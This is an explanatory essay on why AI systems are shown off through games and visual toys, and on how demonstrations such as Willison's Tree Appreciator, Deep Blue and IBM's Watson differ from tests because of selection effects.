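# Why AI companies and users show off AI with games and visual toys, and what such demonstrations reveal about AI capabilities

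## What is an AI demonstration, and how does it differ from a test?

An AI demonstration, or demo, is a performance by an AI system that someone chose to show to an audience. It can be a live stage presentation, a video, or a link that people open and try for themselves. AI companies use demonstrations to introduce new models, and users post their own, many of them small games, 3D scenes or drawings. Eckel, Ernst and Schröter (2023), in *Tech*, a journal issue about technology demonstrations, observe that the public image of AI depends heavily on such performances. In a test, the tester sets the tasks beforehand and counts failures as well as successes, so the same model can look quite different in a test than in a demonstration.

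One example is Tree Appreciator, a small game from October 2026. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) describes making it in *The October inflection point for vibe game development*. During a drive along a Californian road with a lot of trees, Willison opened the ordinary chat window of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and asked for a game about appreciating the differences between two computer-generated trees. He specified Three.js, a widely used JavaScript library for drawing 3D graphics in a web page, and told the model to think hard about making the game fun and beautiful.

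Claude returned a working spot-the-difference game from a single prompt. It shows two 3D trees side by side, grown from the same seed but with three small differences. In Willison's screenshot, the left-hand oak has a bird near the top and a patch of red leaves, and the right-hand one has a squirrel. The player turns the trees, zooms in, taps the differences and collects each finished tree in a "herbarium". It is a browser game, so it runs in a web page without installation, and it works on a phone. Such games are usually written in HTML and JavaScript. Willison found it relaxing and delightful.

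Willison published both the game and the transcript of the chat, which is more than many demonstrations offer. Anyone can play the game and decide whether it is fun. The transcript lets a reader check the exact prompt, the model's replies, and whether a human stepped in with corrections. Such a record is even more useful for longer pieces of work. Willison's *A new way to extract detailed transcripts from Claude Code* presents a tool that turns a whole session with Anthropic's programming software into detailed web pages. But a reader cannot learn from one transcript how many other games the same person asked for that month, or how many other people asked for something similar and got something dull.

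That limit matters for the term "one-shot", which people often use in posts of this kind for a result that came from a single prompt with no further human instruction. (In older machine-learning papers, it means that the prompt contained one worked example.) Tree Appreciator was one-shot. Emberwick, a larger fantasy game in the same post, was not, because Willison kept asking for additions. The term describes only the instructions a person gave, not how much work the model did or how many times the person tried. The model may have worked for hours and revised its output repeatedly, especially if it ran as an agent, which is an AI model that uses tools in a series of steps, for example to write code, run it and correct it. Someone can also send the same prompt ten times, post the best result and still truthfully call it one-shot.

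Turning Tree Appreciator into a test would take a lot of tedious work. Someone would have to write down, say, a hundred ideas for games before seeing any results, send each to the model the same number of times, and have people play every game it produced, including the broken and boring ones. This would create a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which the tester scores every attempt, including failures. Computer enthusiasts have long done something similar with hardware, running the same calculations on different machines to compare their performance.

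Demonstrations and tests provide evidence about different things. A model's ceiling is the best it can do on a kind of task, and its floor is the level it reaches reliably. One good game is strong evidence that the ceiling is at least that high, because people can play it. Willison had thought that models could make things that look like games but could not design ones that are fun to play, and a single fun game is enough to disprove that. One good game reveals very little about the floor, because the model might succeed nearly every time or only now and then. Willison's post ranks a rival model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, slightly lower for its sense of fun, but adds that this is an impression and not the result of an exhaustive study.

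### Experiments and displays

Sociologists of science have argued for decades about the difference between testing something and showing it. In a 1988 paper on public experiments, Harry Collins distinguished experiments, whose outcomes are open, from displays of virtuosity, which the performers have rehearsed. In *Theatres of Failure*, a thesis on digital demonstrations, Perriam (2018) recounts one of Collins's cases, a train crash shown on British television.

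Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, describe a 1984 demonstration prompted by public unease about nuclear waste. Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board moved spent fuel by rail in strong containers called flasks, and many people did not want to take the experts' word that the flasks were safe. So the Board crashed a train into one in front of the cameras. According to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *A look back at 1984 U.K. spent fuel flask test* (2020), a driverless 140-ton diesel locomotive pulling three passenger cars hit a 50-ton flask at 100 miles an hour. Engineers had pressurised the flask to 100 pounds per square inch, and the crash reduced the pressure by 0.29 pounds per square inch. Immediately afterwards, the Board's chairman, Walter Marshall, told reporters that if this did not convince people, nothing would.

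In one sense the crash was plainly a test, since the flask could have split open on live television. But the engineers expected it to hold, and the crash belonged to a wider programme that also included instrumented impact tests under regulatory conditions. IFLScience's *On July 17, 1984, Millions of People Tuned In* concludes that the crash taught little that more conventional tests could not have, and that its point was to show the public something. The flask's survival was real evidence about one flask in one collision, but the broader claim that nobody need worry about the transport of spent fuel had to rest on engineering that the viewers could not see.

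Physicists make a similar distinction in their own work. An article in Europhysics News (2023) describes "demonstration experiments", in which well-established theory already predicts the effect and the aim is to confirm that it occurs. If the effect does not appear, physicists keep the theory and conclude that someone modelled the set-up wrongly or used instruments that were not sensitive enough.

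This suggests that we can tell a demonstration from a test by asking what would have happened if the AI had failed. In a test, the failure would lower the score. Because a failure would spoil a demonstration, the demonstrator fixes the set-up and tries again, or drops the idea and shows something else, and the audience may never learn of the failure.

Tree Appreciator began as a very informal experiment and became a display, so it does not fit neatly on either side of Collins's distinction. When Willison sent the prompt, the outcome was open, because nobody had rehearsed it and a model given the same prompt twice will usually write two different programs. It became a display when Willison liked the result and put it in a blog post. The Generating Board had to be confident before filming began, because it could not take the crash back. Someone who posts AI output can run the experiment first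 and decide afterwards whether to present it as a demonstration, which takes far less effort than rehearsing and serves the same purpose.

### How demonstrators stage technology

The fullest account of how people demonstrate technology is Wally Smith's 2009 study, based on interviews with practitioners who showed business software to prospective customers. Smith borrowed an example from the sociologist Erving Goffman, in which a vacuum-cleaner salesman cleans a patch of carpet in someone's living room. Both people know, as Perriam quotes Smith, that the salesman "is not really cleaning the floor" but showing how somebody would do it with this machine. In Smith's account, the householder isn't deceived and accepts some artifice because an ordinary week of housework would be impractical to show on a sales visit. Smith describes what the audience sees as "a presentable copy of the messy private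 experiment".

Smith called such an occasion a "theatre of use". The name plays on "theatre of proof", the sociologist Bruno Latour's term for the public trials of a vaccine that Louis Pasteur held to persuade an audience of a scientific claim. A software demonstrator wants the audience to imagine using the product in their own working day.

The staging includes decisions about what to leave out. Perriam also describes the work of Catelijne Coopmans, who joined a company selling medical imaging software and helped give its demonstrations at conferences. The staff adjusted what they showed to suit the audience, giving competitors less detail. They also arranged some demonstrations to hide that features did not exist yet or were, in the company's view, not good enough, so the "presentable copy" had no original.

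A demonstration includes much besides the technology itself. Claude Rosental, who defines demos as presentations of the working of technologies, describes a high-tech investment conference he attended in Jerusalem in 2020 in the issue that Eckel and colleagues edited. One session was called "Demo Theater: No Pitches, just Wow", and its programme entry promised popcorn. In it, a company presented a device that uses Wi-Fi signals to detect when an elderly person falls at home. The presentation lasted 10 minutes and 50 seconds, but the demo itself, which showed an old man's fall and the automatic calls to his family and the emergency services, took only 3 minutes and 9 seconds. Talk and slides filled the rest. An investor could reasonably conclude that the device can detect a fall, but it would take a test to find out how many falls it would miss in a year and how many ambulances it would send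 to people who had merely sat down quickly.

AI demonstrations on the internet can spread without their presenter, and viewers can sometimes test them for themselves. Stark and Paravel (2007), in *PowerPoint Demonstrations*, describe the classic demo as an audience, a device and a demonstrator who talks over it, all present at once. They point out that a digital presentation can circulate without its presenter. The link to Tree Appreciator can likewise travel without Willison's remarks about what was and was not studied. Stark and Paravel also see an advantage in this, because anyone can find the material online and use it for counter-demonstrations. A sceptic can open the game, discover that it stutters on an old phone, and post that, which isn't possible with a three-minute scene on a stage or a video clip.

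The other change is that Tree Appreciator is a real game, whereas the salesman's bit of clean carpet is only a sample of the real job. But few viewers need a game about trees. They want to know what they would get if they asked the model for something of their own, and the game is only a sample of that, like the clean carpet. This is easy to forget when the game works so well.

### Where selection enters

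A selection effect is a distortion that arises when a process related to the outcome filters the cases an observer sees. If people post the games they enjoyed and delete the others, a reader of the posts will see mostly enjoyable games, however many bad ones the model produced. The reader does not see the denominator, which is the number of attempts or tasks that the displayed successes came from. The right denominator depends on how the reader found the game. Somebody who reads everything on Willison's blog needs to know how many games Willison tried to make. If a reader instead found Tree Appreciator because strangers were sharing it, the count would have to include the attempts of everyone whose game could have reached that reader in the same way.

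Selection can occur at five stages: which tasks people try, which attempts succeed, which successes they publish, which posts spread, and which posts people remember.

Filtering begins with the choice of prompt, before the model has done anything. Willison had already learned that telling models to use Three.js works very well, and that Claude, which has no image generator of its own, can build attractive 3D objects in code. A prompt based on that experience tends to suit the model's strengths. It is reasonable to use a tool this way, but the tasks in demonstrations are therefore not a fair sample of the tasks people might want done.

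Tree Appreciator worked on the first attempt. When a first attempt disappoints, people usually reword the prompt or start again, and unless somebody keeps a record, viewers can't tell from the final result that there were earlier attempts.

Then a person decides what to publish. Willison's post presents four games, chosen because they convinced their maker that models can now produce fun games with very little guidance. Choosing examples this way makes sense for a blog post, but it is a poor way to estimate how often models succeed. Companies have more at stake when they choose, as the hidden features in Coopmans's account suggest.

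Once a demo is published, the demonstrator no longer controls how it spreads. Rosental notes that entertaining, unexpected and impressive demos are useful to journalists, who need to hold an audience and to argue that something has happened. On social media, as Perriam describes, a platform's algorithm determines which posts reach people outside the author's intended audience. Neither kind of selection depends much on whether a result is typical, so a charming game about trees has an obvious advantage over a correctly reconciled set of accounts, even if the same model produced both.

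People then remember only some of the demos that are left. In their introduction to the journal issue, Eckel and Ernst describe how demos come to serve, in retrospect, as landmarks in the history of a technology. One of their examples is Tesla's 2019 presentation of its Cybertruck, at which the supposedly bulletproof glass broke when a metal ball hit it. Spectacular failures also spread and are remembered, so the last two stages favour striking demos, whether they succeed or fail, and filter out unremarkable ones.

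An honest demonstrator can correct much of the distortion from the earlier stages by saying what else they tried and how often it failed, but can correct almost none from the later ones. Viewers may therefore get a distorted picture even though everyone involved told the truth. The size of the distortion depends on the numbers at each stage, which viewers seldom have. A benchmark removes some of the distortion because the tester fixes the tasks in advance and scores every attempt, so failures cannot drop out between the attempt and the published result. But someone still has to choose the tasks, and a company with twenty benchmark scores can put only the best three in its announcement.

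## Why was AI shown through games long before it could make them?

A match between a machine and a strong human player is both a demonstration and a test. The sponsor chooses the game, the opponent and the date, and can wait until the machine is good enough. But the opponent tries to win in public, under rules that make the result clear. From the 1950s to the late 2010s, companies and laboratories often introduced AI to the public through such matches.

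The appeal of game-playing machines is older than computers. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) describes the Mechanical Turk, a machine that appeared to play chess, which Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1770 to entertain the Empress Maria Theresa. A human player hidden inside it beat Benjamin Franklin and Napoleon. Audiences already took good chess as a sign of a mind, and still did when real chess programs arrived.

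### The matches and their sponsors

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that improved with practice. It recorded the positions it met and whether they led to a win or a loss, and used those records in later games. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* dates its first public showing to a television broadcast on 24 February 1956. IBM's president, Thomas Watson, arranged a showing for shareholders and predicted that the company's stock would rise by fifteen points. It did, although that doesn't prove that the program caused the rise. In 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, a self-described checkers master. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* acknowledges that the program's later record against people was mixed, so the win over Nealey slightly overstates how well it played.

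In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played six games against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Distillations' *Thinking Machines* reports that the last game was played in a small television studio 35 floors up a Manhattan skyscraper, while chess fans watched the broadcast in a nearby auditorium. Kasparov resigned that game after 19 moves and lost the match. IBM had spent millions of dollars on the machine, which could evaluate 200 million positions a second, and took it apart straight afterwards. Ensmenger notes that six games against one opponent were too few even to earn Deep Blue an Elo rating, the number chess players use to compare their strength.

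The match brought IBM attention. *Newsweek* put it on the cover as "The Brain's Last Stand", and the company wanted more such publicity. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, 2010), a set of slides about IBM's next big contest, lists the project's three aims as scientific advances, relevance to IBM's customers, and "Capture the Broader Imagination". Under the third aim, Ferrucci put "The Next Deep Blue". The project produced Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

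Other companies then adopted the format. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in a five-game match. The win was a very public success for DeepMind and for deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The Computer History Museum uses the match to illustrate the rise of deep learning.

Video games came next. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the strategy game StarCraft II partly from hundreds of thousands of matches that the game's publisher had released, and became able to beat top players. In 2019, OpenAI held a tournament where its system OpenAI Five beat a professional team twice at the team battle game Dota 2, though it had mastered only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. OpenAI then let the public play against it. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, it beat 99.4% of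 the people who tried, but within days some players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably, which nobody could have learned from the tournament alone.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, thought publicity was the main reason for such projects. He said researchers would be doing something else if the public had no interest in these "flashy 'milestones'". Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, called games a convenient proving ground for algorithms that could later help with real problems. Both explanations can be right, and both fit Ferrucci's slide.

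### Why games suited researchers

The scientific case for games goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon, who in 1950 published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. Shannon argued that chess has exact rules and an exact goal, and is neither trivially easy nor hopelessly hard. The exact goal means people can agree on whether a program has succeeded.

Programs can also practice games quickly and safely. TD-Gammon, IBM's backgammon program of 1992, played about 300,000 games against itself in a month. OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 180 years of Dota every day for weeks. A program that learns by trial and error can fail that often in a game without hurting anyone, but not in medicine or driving.

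Chess also came with human institutions. Players had a standard notation, which let programmers enter old games into a computer, and tournaments and ratings, which could measure a program's progress. Ensmenger thinks this mattered a great deal to a field whose predictions often failed. It mattered even more after the Lighthill Report, a harsh British review of AI research, led to funding cuts.

These advantages don't explain why only some games became public showpieces. Mike Cook, an AI researcher and game designer, told VentureBeat that a showpiece needs a clear standard to beat, a game that non-players have at least heard of, and a victory that feels meaningful. Chess and Go meet all three conditions. Winning at a shooting game such as Call of Duty would be less impressive, because people expect computers to react quickly. Whether a victory feels meaningful depends on what spectators find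 hard, which is a poor guide to what is hard for a computer. People find chess much harder than recognising a cup on a table, but for decades chess was the easier task for computers.

### How chess changed the research

Ensmenger argues that chess both advertised AI and steered researchers towards the methods that won at chess. Drosophila, the fruit fly in the article's title, had a similar effect on genetics. Once laboratories adopted it, they concentrated on questions that suited the fly, such as how traits pass between generations, and neglected others, such as how embryos develop.

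In chess the equivalent was a procedure called minimax. The program works out its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on to a chosen depth. It gives each final position a score, high if White is doing well and low if Black is, and then works backwards. Suppose White has two moves. After move A, Black can reach a position worth +3 or one worth −2. After move B, Black can reach +1 or 0. Black will choose the lower score, so A is worth −2 and B is worth 0, and White should play B.

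A program can't search a whole game of chess this way. With an average of 38 legal moves at each of 84 turns, the number of possible games has more than 130 digits. So the program has to stop early and estimate how good each position is. A faster computer can look further ahead before making these estimates, so a minimax program gets better with faster hardware, even without new ideas.

Shannon had hoped for a selective program that would examine only the promising moves, as strong human players do. But minimax was easy to write, hard to break and good at winning. After a minimax program called Chess 4.0 won the American computer championship in the early 1970s, researchers almost entirely gave up on the selective approach. Tournaments rewarded wins, whether or not the programs helped explain human thought. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, complained in 1997 that computer chess had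 developed as if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 "breeding racing Drosophila".

Game demonstrations also helped researchers dismiss critics. In 1965, as part of a much broader attack on AI, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked a chess program that had lost to a ten-year-old. Researchers later arranged for him to play a newer program, MacHack, which won. They publicised the result with some glee, though Dreyfus had never claimed to play well and his loss had no bearing on his broader argument.

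Ensmenger's evidence is strong for computer chess but weaker for AI as a whole, because nobody can rerun the 1970s with a different game and see what the field would have discovered. The later history of Go also complicates the argument, because it shows that games can push research towards more general methods if the easy method fails at them. Ensmenger reported that some researchers were turning to Go because brute-force search hardly worked on it. Five years later, AlphaGo beat Lee with neural networks that picked out promising moves for a search to examine, which is fairly close to what Shannon had wanted.

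Demonstrations that were not contests could also mislead. Around 1970 Terry Winograd, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote SHRDLU, a program that controlled a simulated robot arm over a table of coloured blocks. A person typed instructions in ordinary English, and the program moved the blocks and answered questions about what it had done and why. SHRDLU seemed to understand language, but its world contained so few kinds of objects and actions that Winograd could write rules for nearly everything in it. The approach did not scale up, because nobody could write such rules for the subjects of everyday conversation.

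### Watson from quiz show to cancer care

IBM's Watson is the clearest case of a company trying to sell what it had shown. *Jeopardy!* has quirky, allusive clues, and early versions of the system took about two hours to answer one, often getting it badly wrong. One clue asked for something whose end in 1918 had deserved an exclamation point in the *New York Times*, and Watson answered "a sentence" instead of World War I. Ferrucci (2013) recalls that the team tested Watson on randomly selected old questions so that nobody could unconsciously favour the kinds it was good at. By late 2010 it was winning about 70% of its games against former champions, according to TechTarget's *IBM Watson supercomputer*. IBM therefore had real test results to support the demonstration, but still had a fair chance of losing the match.

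Adam Nedeff, who researches the history of game shows, writes that IBM contacted *Jeopardy!* once its programmers were sure that Watson was ready. The show recorded the match at IBM's research centre in January 2011, with executives and major clients in the audience. Watson won with $77,147, while Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two best players in the show's history, finished with $24,000 and $21,600. IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* also recounts Watson's famous mistake of answering "Toronto" in the US cities category. About 15 million people watched the match.

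IBM gave its $1 million prize to charity, Scientific American reported in *Paging Dr. Watson*. It expected to make its money in medicine, but its quiz machine, Watson, was not yet useful there. Mike Barborak, an engineer on Watson, told IEEE Spectrum in *IBM’s Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* that you could not give it a medical record of several hundred pages and ask what was wrong with the patient. Most quiz clues can be answered with a single fact. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) describes an attempt to extend Watson from quiz clues to patient cases by breaking each case into separate pieces of information and reasoning from those.

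The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston was one of the first hospitals to sign up for IBM's Watson. In October 2013, it and IBM announced the hospital's own expert adviser on cancer. Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* reported that the project was on hold by the end of 2016. An audit found that the hospital had spent $62.1 million and skirted its university's purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017).

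IBM developed a separate product, Watson for Oncology, with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The medical news outlet STAT investigated it in a September 2017 article, which Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient for it and related products. A nurse or doctor entered the patient's details, and the system marked possible treatments green, orange or red. A couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had taught it which treatments they preferred, although IBM's marketing suggested that it found insights in a mass of medical data. The system looked up articles to support its recommendations, but the recommendations themselves came from what the doctors had taught it, which did not take account of which patients had lived longer.

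Nearly all the research on the product measured how often it agreed with local doctors. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites agreement of 96.4% for lung cancer in India, but only 56% for cervical cancer in one set of Thai cases. A Danish hospital found agreement of about 33% and dropped the product. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies covering 2,463 patients and also measured agreement. High agreement suggests that the system's advice was conventional, but it can't show that patients did better, and the low Danish figure might only mean that doctors there treat cancer differently from doctors in New York. STAT also found that all but one of the studies were run by a paying customer, had IBM staff among their authors, or both.

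More than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back their Watson cancer projects by 2018, according to the trade magazine MM+M. IBM's health division had nearly $1 billion in revenue but made no profit. In January 2022 the investment firm Francisco Partners (2022) announced it would buy the division's data and analytics business. The reported price was more than $1 billion, and IBM kept the core Watson technology (Ridley, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*).

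### Did the quiz win mislead the buyers?

Watson's *Jeopardy!* win helped IBM get a hearing at Memorial Sloan Kettering. Ari Caroline, who worked there, first heard of Watson through the excitement about the show on Twitter. But Caroline told the podcast Aventine's *How IBM’s Big Bet Failed* that the hospital's researchers knew Watson couldn't simply be applied to cancer research, and had proposed to develop it jointly with IBM. They felt cheated because IBM sent corporate staff who wanted patient data and doctors' time, and never really began the research.

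Some other buyers did misunderstand the product. The head of chest cancer care at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told patients that they were getting "a worldwide consultation", when the treatment advice came from one hospital in New York. A quiz show could hardly have given buyers that idea, which owes more to IBM's marketing. At least one customer wanted Watson for its fame. Casey Ross, one of the STAT reporters, describes a hospital doctor who admitted that the hospital had first taken up Watson because it seemed good for marketing.

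Several of the worst problems would have existed even if Watson had never been on television. Lynda Chin, who led the MD Anderson project, found that medical records were full of abbreviations, errors and private shorthand, and that no hospital had enough patients to reveal the patterns doctors wanted. Even clean data can be misleading. Isaac Kohane, who studies medical data at Harvard, gives the example of white men in late middle age with a low white blood cell count. Of those tested at three in the morning, 53% died within three years, compared with fewer than 3% of those tested at three in the afternoon. Hospitals draw blood at night from people who are already very ill, so the hour of the test predicted survival better than the cell count did.

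The game probably did harm by making medicine look like a similar task. On *Jeopardy!*, Watson could usually stay silent when its confidence was low. Caroline says that at Memorial Sloan Kettering it made recommendations even when it lacked enough information. The quiz was good evidence that a computer could answer short factual questions, but IBM used it to sell hospitals a different ability. A trial with patients could have shown the difference early, but IBM did not run one before selling the product.

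### When the model makes the game

With generative AI, which produces text, images and code on request, people can demonstrate AI by having it make a game as well as play one. Deep Blue played chess, which people had refined over centuries, whereas Claude wrote Tree Appreciator, a spot-the-difference game from October 2026, for people to play. Claude has no opponent looking for its weaknesses, and no rule determines whether it has won. One player may reasonably find the game relaxing while another is bored after a minute. Some researchers have devised ways to score such games, but they have to decide for themselves what counts as a good one.

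This makes Tree Appreciator more like SHRDLU's table of blocks than like a chess match. But SHRDLU could do nothing outside its blocks world, while users can also ask the model that wrote Tree Appreciator for a spreadsheet or a letter. Viewers therefore have more reason to expect some of the skill to carry over, though they can't tell how much from the game alone.

Failures have also become easier to hide. Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue in a public match in 1996, and IBM had to try again the next year. If Tree Appreciator had been dull, Simon Willison could have chosen not to show it to anyone.

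## Do today's demonstrations really cluster around games and visual toys?

The answer depends on who chooses the demonstrations. On their own websites, AI companies introduce new models mainly with software engineering, office work and science, though they sometimes include a game. A count of launch pages supports this fairly well. Games and 3D scenes seem much more prominent in what users post in the days after a launch, and some journalists then pick out the games. The evidence about users is weaker because it comes from press coverage of their posts.

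### A count of four launch pages

The count covers the pages introducing four Anthropic and OpenAI models in the summer and autumn of 2026: Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. It includes the first group of specific tasks on each page that the company says the model has done. Benchmark scores and customer quotations are excluded, but a task that an outside tester carried out is included if the company describes it in its own words.

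Each demonstration's category depends on what its result is for. Games are for playing, and other visual pieces, such as animations or 3D scenes, are for looking at. Everything else counts as work, including programming, engineering, science, office tasks and household chores.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes three work tasks. The model rebuilt a machine part as a 3D design from a drawing it could not view directly. It also fixed a bug in a package manager, a program that installs other software. An engineer at a trading firm used the model to build a market data feed for a new exchange.

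OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists eight outputs of "computer use", which means operating ordinary programs through the screen as a person would. They are a circuit board, an Excel competition, game development, a US income tax form, website quality checks, a task in the business-chart program Power BI, a car transmission, and the formatting of a legal document. It also lists five household tasks: a search for a paediatrician, apartment hunting, an appointment at the motor vehicle office, low-carb snacks, and an analysis of kindergartens.

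Only one of those thirteen is a game. The car transmission is hard to classify because it could be engineering work or just an illustration. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) mentions an animated automobile among the things OpenAI says Astra can create, so the transmission was probably an animation and is counted here as a visual piece.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a game alongside two ordinary software tasks. One tester completed a migration of 680,000 lines of code in less than a day, which Anthropic says would have taken an engineering team weeks. Anthropic asked the model to cut the loading time of every page in a web app, which it did in 39 of 40 tries. Another tester had several Claude models build a game from a single prompt, and Opus 5.5 scored highest for graphics and polish.

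The opening summary of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) includes no games. (Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards.) Anthropic reports that the model helped its engineers with otherwise infeasible software migrations, designed three working electronic devices, and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. It also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. The summary also mentions progress on robotics evaluations, but the count leaves these out because they are test results.

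| Model introduced | Games | Other visual pieces | Work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 20 |

Two of the 23 tasks are games and one is another kind of visual piece, which together make up 13%. More than half of the tasks come from OpenAI's page, but weighting each page equally gives a similar share, 12%.

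The share depends more on the sorting rule than on the weighting. The machine part and the circuit board are engineering, but they would also look good in a video. If they counted as visual pieces, the share would rise to five in 23, about 22%. The figure for Opus 5 is also too low in one respect. Anthropic promises "much stronger visual outputs" on its page and displays some, but the count omits them because it includes only tasks that the company describes.

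The exact percentage therefore means little, because the sample is only four pages from two companies and leaves out Google, which has its own habits. The count also gives a phrase in a list the same weight as a polished video, although a visitor may watch the video and skip the list. It can still rule out the claim that companies introduce their models mainly with games, since even with the most generous sorting, more than three quarters of the tasks are something else. Games appear only on the pages for Astra and Opus 5.5, where they come third in the list.

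The three Opus 5.5 examples also differ in how much a reader can learn from them. Anthropic gives the number of tries and the one failure for the web-page result, but in the same passage it doesn't say how many games each model made or how the tester scored them. The game comparison also included only Claude models, so it is evidence that Opus 5.5 improved on other Claude models, but not that it beat other companies' models.

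### Different showcases for different audiences

Companies also show what their models can do outside launch pages. On the day Astra came out, OpenAI published *Playco cut manual fixes 50% prototyping games with GPT-6 Astra* (2026), about a start-up building tools for professional game developers. Playco turned a "grey box", a plain version of a game without its finished artwork, into three themed prototypes. It reported half as many manual fixes as with the previous model.

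Playco makes games for a living, so a demonstration that looks like a toy to most viewers may be a realistic sample of somebody's job. This weakens any count that treats games and work as separate categories. It doesn't support the premise that demonstrations cluster around games and visual toys, though, since most people who see a generated game are not game developers.

OpenAI uses different examples for other customers. On a separate page for businesses, it describes early users who optimise computer chips, look for discrepancies in financial statements and produce slide decks that match their company's style. In November 2026 it published *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*, a showcase of mechanical and electrical engineering that begins with the design of a device. Someone who saw only that page might conclude that AI demonstrations cluster around hardware.

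Anthropic's product page for its latest model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, covers a similar range of uses under six headings. The first five are coding, agents, scientific research, data analysis and financial analysis. The sixth, design for 3D, hardware and motion, includes interactive 3D worlds and animations, but also hardware components and robotics.

Both companies also rely heavily on benchmarks. On the Astra page, OpenAI lists about forty rows of scores under headings such as coding, cybersecurity, and science and health. None of them measures whether the model can make a good game. The closest is ARC-AGI-3, but there the model plays a game rather than making one, working out unfamiliar environments level by level. This choice of scores suggests that OpenAI doesn't want the public to judge Astra by its games.

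Still, OpenAI does encourage people to make games. It says Astra brings better visual judgment to the websites, games, applications and renderings it builds. It also advertises Sites, a ChatGPT feature that lets the model create, host and share a game from a prompt. OpenAI doesn't need to fill its own launch page with games, because its users can make and distribute them with Sites.

### The game wave of August 2026

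Many users showed off Opus 5 with games after its release. On 2 August, the technology site The Decoder published *Claude Opus 5 pushes prompt-to-game AI from rough color blocks* (Kobsik, 2026), which collected examples from the preceding few days. They included a first-person shooter, a snowboarding demo, a submarine game, a kart racer and a copy of the building game Minecraft.

Kobsik also described several demonstrations that were not really games. One user generated a Roman siege weapon with a working control panel, set in front of a castle. Another made a landscape with millions of blades of grass that bend in the wind. A third asked for a car on a dirt road and compared it with a year-old model's output, which was flat blocks of colour. Other examples were a 3D helicopter and a set of physics scenes in which a tornado crossed a field and a wrecking ball hit a block of flats.

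If the physics scenes count as one item, there are ten user demonstrations. Under the rule used for the launch pages, five are games, five are other visual pieces and none is work. This contrasts sharply with the companies' 13%, but Kobsik set out to write about games and 3D scenes and was unlikely to include work examples, so the ten can't establish what share of all users' posts were visual. They do suggest that "games" is too narrow a name for the trend, since half of them were other things to look at or play around with.

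Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* covered the same wave as a possible threat to a $300 billion industry. Players on the social network X were posting videos of games with titles such as "Modern Claudefare", many of which resembled Call of Duty and Counter-Strike. Many of the games' makers said they had used Opus 5 or DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Axios also found gentler games about boat racing and exploring dungeons, and some that resembled Animal Crossing.

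Axios traces many of the games in those posts to the "Gauntlet Loop", a prompting method that Matt Shumer, an AI investor who also builds video games, had developed in the preceding weeks. The posts were therefore not all independent choices. Shumer hosted many of the games on a website. He had also made Claude of Duty, the shooter in Kobsik's article, in which code generates everything on the screen, and had published its prompt and source code.

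When one person supplies a method, a famous example and a place to play the results, other people will probably make similar things. A hundred shooter games posted on X could then reflect that week's fashion rather than a hundred separate decisions that a shooter was the best way to judge a new model.

In August, Axios reported that models at the time could really only remake existing games, and that anything that looked original could take many expensive rounds of prompting. If so, that may be another reason for the sameness, since the cheapest way to join in was to ask for a version of a famous game. But the report may have been too pessimistic, or may have soon become outdated, because Simon Willison's Tree Appreciator, which isn't a copy of any well-known title, came from a single prompt in October.

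### Games as the users' own test

People also used these demonstrations to test and compare models. Kobsik reports that rebuilding Minecraft from a single prompt had become an informal test of new models. Pankaj Kumar's version had an endless world with 15 kinds of landscape and took 25 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Other users sent the same prompt to several models and compared the results. The maker of the siege weapon had already tried its prompt on GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, whose versions had fewer working parts. The group that made the physics scenes said that, of four models, only Opus 5 handled all three scenes convincingly.

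These comparisons are better than a single success because the viewer also sees some weaker results. But Kobsik points out that they lack standard tasks, a rating scale and any control over how many attempts each model gets. A user could run a favourite model three times and its rivals once, and the comparison would look just as fair.

People were already showing off AI with games before Opus 5. When Anthropic released the earlier Claude Fable 5, Outlook Respawn reported on early tests by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies AI. Mollick had used a single prompt to generate several playable games, including an exploration game, an arcade game in the style of Snake, and a piece inspired by Rilke's *Duino Elegies*. The only other product in the report was a map of travel times. Mollick also said that the model could work on long, complex specifications for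 up to 12 hours, which matters more to most employers but gives reporters less to describe.

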